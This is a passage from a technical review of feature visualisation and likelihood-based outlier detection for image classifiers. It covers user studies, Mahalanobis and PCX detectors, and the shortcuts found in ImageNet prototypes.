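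The researchers also checked whether the harder photographs belonged to a different mode of the unit's response, which would have made the task unfair. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. One neuron's activations over all of ImageNet may therefore contain no separate groups for a mixture model to identify. Subclasses could still exist within a class. The swimming dogs, for example, would make up only about 0.004% of ImageNet, too few to be visible in the overall histogram.

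### Newer optimised images

Most of these results concern one optimisation method, from Olah and colleagues' *Feature Visualization* (2017). Later methods produce images that people find easier to use. One of them, MACO, constrains the optimised image to have frequencies in the same proportions as natural photographs. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes an occlusion experiment with 191 recruited participants, who saw images from the 2017 method, images from one of two versions of MACO, or no images. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which analyses data from 174 of the participants, both versions of MACO led to significantly more correct answers than the 2017 method.

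The experiment used units from the output layer, each of which stands for a named class, so it provides little evidence about units deeper inside the network. It also had no group that saw photographs, so it cannot show whether MACO images now help viewers as much as photographs do.

*VITAL* (2025) introduces a method that brings the statistics of an optimised image's activations closer to those of real images. In a study with 58 participants, its images scored higher than those of other feature visualisation methods on three tasks. In the hardest task, where participants had to work out what the network encoded without being given options, the median similarity between their answers and the correct class was more than 0.2 higher with VITAL. Photographs may therefore have a smaller lead over feature visualisations than they had in 2020, but only a direct comparison could settle this.

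### When an optimised image misleads

A clear image can still mislead viewers about how a network processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an ordinary Inception V1 network. They optimised an image for each output class, ran it through the network, and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs. If the image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats.

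They measured similarity by rank correlation and rescaled it so that 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average between photographs of different classes. For example, if those averages were 0.6 and 0.2 and an optimised image of a cat had a correlation of 0.24 with photographs of cats, its score would be $(0.24 - 0.2)/(0.6 - 0.2) = 0.1$. Over the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to zero, which means their activations resembled those of photographs of the right class about as little as photographs of other classes do. The similarity rose only in the last third.

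Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That seems too strong as a general claim, because participants in Borowski and colleagues' study used such visualisations to predict responses to photographs correctly 82% of the time. The two results are compatible, because an optimised image can indicate what a unit prefers even if the network processes that image differently from a photograph. The similarity test is evidence against using optimised images to infer how the network processes natural ones.

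They also prove a limit on what a viewer can learn about a function from its extremes. Suppose the viewer knows the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, together with those two values. If the viewer guesses the midpoint for every other image, no guess will be off by more than half the range. Under the theorem, no rule for reading the two images guarantees a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even a correct guess about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Two units could both peak on the same picture of a dog and reach their minimum on the same grey square, yet one might respond strongly to cats and the other hardly at all.

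This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but trained networks may be regular enough for the extremes to be informative in practice. Someone with access to the network can also bring about the worst case deliberately. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit that made the visualisations of units show arbitrary pictures, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A mixture avoids part of the problem because its examples are photographs that the network processed in the normal way. But how often each activation occurs doesn't determine which new images will produce it. Two neurons can have identical histograms even if one responds most strongly to dogs and the other to cats. Viewers can tell them apart only by looking at the example images, and they still have to generalise from those examples. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining optimised images with photographs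 from the dataset, but add that other researchers have shown how to manipulate the choice of photographs too.

### Which shared property matters?

Photographs contain many things at once, so viewers can easily generalise from them wrongly. The nine images nearest to the mean of the swimming component might all show water, wet fur, a head without visible legs and a horizontal line where the dog meets the surface. Most people would call this cluster "dogs in water". But the network might have grouped the images because the legs are missing, in which case a dog behind a garden wall would belong to the same component.

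An optimised image could help here if it showed a head without legs or water. Supporters of optimised images claim that they can separate features that nearly always occur together in photographs, such as a dog's eyes and its face. The occlusion experiment found no such advantage, at least for the 2017 method. La Rosa and colleagues' formulas narrow down the possibilities by matching activations to labelled regions instead of whole photographs, but they can only use concepts that someone has labelled. Konforti and colleagues supplied the names in their inference graphs themselves.

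Bäuerle and colleagues informally checked whether people interpret clusters in the same way by asking eight machine-learning practitioners to give a short title to each group of images in their paper. Agreement was high. For clusters in successive layers, for example, most participants chose titles close to "winged animals", "butterflies" and "yellow butterfly". But the researchers had selected these groups for publication, and agreement isn't evidence that a title is correct. All eight people could write "dogs in water" for a cluster that formed because of missing legs. The researchers acknowledge that a concept people agree on might not match what the model responds to.

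The controlled experiments used images that strongly activate single units, and none showed viewers the components of a Gaussian mixture. Their results therefore support, only by analogy, the use of photographs and contrasting examples to explain components. A direct test could show people images from two components and ask them to sort new photographs, including some near the boundary. It would also need photographs edited to separate properties that usually occur together, such as a swimming dog with its legs visible through clear water. Otherwise, someone who sorted by the wrong property could still get nearly every image right.

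## Detection tests: low likelihood as a sign of an unusual decision

Software can compute a density for every decision a network makes, while people can look at only a small fraction of them. A low density means that few training images led to a similar decision, so someone should perhaps check that decision. PCX, which fits a Gaussian mixture to the relevances for each class, can produce warnings this way.

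### Turning a density into a warning

The network first predicts a class $k$. The software then computes the log-likelihood of the input's vector $\nu$ under that class's mixture:

$$L^k(\nu) = \log \sum_t w_t\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_t, \Sigma_t)$$

The user sets a cut-off, such as the likelihood that 95% of held-out images of the class exceed, and treats anything below it as unusual. The detector will then wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 inputs are out of place and the detector flags 9 of them. It will also flag about 50 ordinary inputs, so only about 15% of its warnings will be correct.

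For a single Gaussian, the log-likelihood is a constant minus half of

$$d^2 = (\nu - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\nu - \mu)$$

where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation against the class's usual variation in that direction. It can rank images very differently from ordinary (Euclidean) distance. Suppose a fur channel and an ear channel both respond more strongly when a dog fills more of the picture. Each has a mean activation of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 among dogs, and their correlation is 0.95.

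| Fur and ear activations | Euclidean distance from the mean | $d^2$ | Share of the class at least as far by $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 13% |
| 6 and 4 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 0.7% |

The first photograph is four times as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is just a close-up, in which both channels respond strongly. The second has slightly more fur than average and slightly less ear, a combination that hardly ever occurs in this class. A cut-off of $d^2 = 6.0$ would accept 95% of the class, so only the second photograph would trigger a warning.

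### The Mahalanobis detector

The best-known detector of this kind uses activations and a single Gaussian per class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score of an input with activation vector $f(x)$ is

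$$M(x) = \max_c\; -(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

which is the negative squared distance to the nearest class.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by the form of the classifier's last layer. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the log-odds between two classes are a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, as they were between two clusters in NEON. An ordinary classifier's log-odds have the same form, because its last layer computes weighted sums and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. This doesn't prove that the activations are Gaussian, since many non-Gaussian distributions lead to the same odds. Lee and colleagues say only that the activations "might" be Gaussian, and support the idea by showing that assigning images to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as the original classifier.

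One test measured how well the detector could tell photographs of house numbers from the CIFAR-10 photographs on which a ResNet was trained. With a cut-off that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for softmax confidence, the highest probability the network gives to any class. Two additions raised the figure to 96.4%. One combines scores from several layers, and the other slightly alters each image to bring it closer to its nearest class before scoring it. But Lee and colleagues tuned these additions on examples of the house numbers. When they tuned them on artificially disturbed CIFAR-10 images instead, the detector found 75.8%. That figure is probably a better guide to performance in practice, where nobody knows in advance what the unusual inputs will look like.

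PCX uses the likelihood under the predicted class, whereas the Mahalanobis detector uses the distance to the nearest class. If a network labels an image "dog" but the image's vector is typical of a fox, PCX can flag the mismatch, while the Mahalanobis detector may not.

PCX also gives each component its own covariance, which makes raw log-likelihoods hard to compare between classes. If the standard deviations of one class are twice those of another in all 512 channels of a layer, its log-likelihood is about 355 lower at the same Mahalanobis distance. A single cut-off for all classes would flag many ordinary images from classes whose activations vary more, so each class needs its own cut-off.

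### What several components add

A single Gaussian can give its highest density to the empty space between two subclasses. Suppose half the images in a class have values around −4 on some measurement and half around +4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A single Gaussian fitted to the whole class peaks at 0, where there are almost no images. A two-component mixture gives 0 a density about 1,500 times lower than the centre of either group, so a test for low likelihood under the mixture would flag an image there.

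### The PCX results

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* compares PCX with three other detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or CUB-200 (a dataset of 200 bird species). One of these detectors, the energy score, is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores, so it is high when at least one class score is high. The outliers came from unrelated datasets, such as indoor scenes and close-ups of textures. The table gives each detector's AUC, averaged over three network types and four outlier datasets. AUC is the probability, in percent, that the detector rates a random ordinary image as more typical than a random outlier.

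| Detector | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX, Gaussian likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| PCX, Euclidean distance to the prototype | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| Softmax confidence | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy score | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |

PCX does best on the bird dataset, CUB-200, while the energy score is slightly better on average on the other two datasets. The energy score's low average on CUB-200 comes mostly from EfficientNet, where its AUC on LSUN's indoor scenes is 47.7. On VGG and ResNet alone, the energy score averages 95.7, compared with 98.5 for PCX. Including the covariances helps most on CIFAR-10, where the score is 6.3 points higher than with plain distance.

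According to the paper's appendix, PCX used mixtures with only one component in these tests, so the results do not show whether several components per class improve detection. The appendix says this after describing the ImageNet test, but it seems to apply to all three datasets. The earlier test with related animal species gives better evidence for additional components, because more prototypes improved outlier detection there. That test was also much harder, since a Siamese cat resembles a Persian cat far more than a living room resembles a bird.

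It is also hard to tell why PCX outperforms the Mahalanobis detector. Unlike that detector, PCX uses relevances, normalises them, gives each class its own covariance and scores only the predicted class. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but more recent results on the Mahalanobis detector make normalisation a strong candidate.

### The length of the activation vector

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested detectors on 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of outliers to find out why the Mahalanobis detector works well on some networks and poorly on others that classify equally well. For example, with a cut-off that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the detector missed 58.2% of the outliers in the NINCO dataset on a SwinV2 network but only 31.3% on a slightly less accurate vision transformer.

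They found that the lengths of SwinV2's activation vectors vary far more than they would if each class were Gaussian with the shared covariance. The vectors' deviations from the class means also have heavy tails, and the variances differ between classes. The Gaussian model fits the vision transformer's activations much better.

These variations in length can make an almost blank image look typical. Suppose a class mean has length 2, and an ordinary image of the class has a vector of length 6 in the same direction, 4 units from the mean. A plain black image might produce a vector of length 0.5. That vector is at most 2.5 units from the mean whatever its direction, so by Euclidean distance the black image looks more typical than the ordinary one. The same can happen with Mahalanobis distance. On SwinV2, the detector failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, missing at least 10% of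 the images in each failed test.

The fix is to divide every activation vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance. With this change, SwinV2 passed all 17 tests, and the share of NINCO outliers missed fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The table shows averages over all 44 networks.

| Detector | Outliers missed |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised vectors | 34.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
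| Softmax confidence | 52.7% |
| Energy score | 53.0% |

Normalising improved the Mahalanobis detector on 41 of the networks. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose vectors already had well-behaved lengths. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) applies the same normalisation before computing Mahalanobis distances, so that a few directions with very large variance don't make the covariance matrix unstable.

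PCX also removes differences in overall size when it normalises its relevances, so some of its lead may come from this step rather than from using relevances. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC for LSUN scenes on the VGG bird network was 16.9, which means it usually rated the scenes as more typical than the bird images. Short activation vectors could produce this result. Comparing PCX with normalised activations on the same networks would show how much the relevances contribute.

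The energy score and the Mahalanobis detector rank in the opposite order in the two studies, which use different networks, outliers and measures. Müller and Hein write that attempts to apply Gaussian mixtures to activations from already trained networks at ImageNet scale have so far been unsuccessful. The PCX test on ImageNet does not contradict this, because it used only the first 50 classes, all animals, with one Gaussian component per class.

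Other recent detectors use simpler densities. *GHOST* (2025) fits one Gaussian with a diagonal covariance to each class. *GEM* (2025) is for AI agents that operate phones and computers through their screens. It reduces each input to a single number, its distance from the centre of the training data, and fits a mixture to these distances, using BIC to choose the number of components. Like the distances in *ProtoSeam*, these contain no information about direction. On smartphone inputs, *GEM*'s accuracy was 99.8% with one underlying model and 33.1% with another.

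### Outliers that share the features of a known class

A better density estimate cannot detect an outlier if the network gives it the same activations as a familiar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 53.7, barely better than chance. Training did not require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, because fur and a face were enough to tell cats from trucks and aeroplanes.

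Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. To estimate the best possible performance on four ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of both ordinary images and outliers, although a real detector would not have the outliers to train on. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder outliers from ordinary images.

Even when the activations contain the difference, the detector may give it too little weight. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the directions most useful for one set of outliers raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But those directions made detection worse for other sets, so a developer can't choose the right ones without knowing what the outliers will be.

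Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier's activations or confidence to detect outliers is fundamentally misguided. This goes too far as practical advice, because a detector that catches two thirds of outliers can still be useful. But their criticism does rule out treating a high likelihood as evidence that an input belongs to the training distribution.

The same failure can be informative when the goal is explanation. If the detector misses a photograph of a dog because the image falls in the middle of the "cat" cluster, the cluster still describes the network's activations correctly, and a viewer learns that the network barely distinguishes the two animals.

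### What people found in the prototypes and outliers

Dreyer and colleagues used low likelihoods to find individual decisions worth examining. A VGG-16 network correctly recognised an ostrich behind a fence, but the likelihood was low, and a comparison with the nearest prototype showed that the decision relied heavily on fence features. The researchers also found a group of outliers in the ImageNet class "carton": photographs of cats sitting in cartons. Cat features had increased the network's score for "carton". Softmax confidence was high for these images, so a warning based on it would probably have missed them.

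The prototypes revealed further problems, some of them in the training data:

- In the class "carton", the most characteristic feature of the prototype was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image.
- "Tiger cat" contained tigers, "passenger car" (a railway carriage) contained buses and cars, and "lacewing" contained leopard lacewings, which are butterflies. ImageNet's creators collected images by keyword search, which probably explains these wrong labels.
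- One prototype for "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, showed soldiers whose heads were outside the picture. Random cropping during data preparation had removed the helmets, and the network had learned to use the uniforms.
- Prototypes for "Windsor tie" and "milk can" relied on blur, because many training images in these classes had low resolution.

PCX also missed an outlier because of blur. VGG-16 classified a blurry LSUN scene as "Windsor tie", and PCX accepted the decision as typical of the class because blur was highly relevant both to it and to one of the prototypes. When the same network correctly recognised a low-resolution photograph of an ambulance, PCX flagged the decision because ambulance decisions don't usually rely on blur. Whether PCX flagged a blurry image therefore depended on how common blur was in the training images of the predicted class.

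### Common shortcuts look ordinary

The blurred tie is an example of a general limitation. A likelihood measures how common a decision is, so a shortcut that the network uses on many training images will produce high likelihoods. About a fifth of the horse photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied contained a source tag that the classifier used as evidence. A mixture could give these images their own component with a weight of 0.2. This weight lowers their log-likelihood by only $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ compared with a component that held the whole class. In a layer of 512 neurons, the log-likelihoods of images drawn from one Gaussian already have a standard deviation of 16, so the weight would push hardly any tagged horses below the cut-off.

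Adding components can make a previously detected shortcut look ordinary. The cats in cartons were outliers when PCX used one Gaussian for the class, but they got their own prototype when Dreyer and colleagues used more Gaussians. A developer who looks only at low likelihoods would then miss them.

Good detection scores also don't show that the components correspond to the network's reasons. A mixture of activations could detect nearly every room through a channel for straight horizontal edges, even if that channel had no effect on any class score. This error is less likely with relevances, but a high AUC still shows only that the outliers' relevances differ from those of ordinary images. To find out whether the watermark is a reason for the answer "carton", one would have to remove it from the photographs and see whether the class score falls, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse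 tags.

Someone therefore has to inspect the prototypes as well as the outliers. This is manageable because each class has only a few prototypes, and the findings can be used to set warnings. For the class "buckeye", a kind of chestnut, one prototype showed whole trees without visible fruit. Dreyer and colleagues suggest attaching a warning to new predictions close to this doubtful prototype. The software would then flag a photograph of such a tree even though its likelihood is high.
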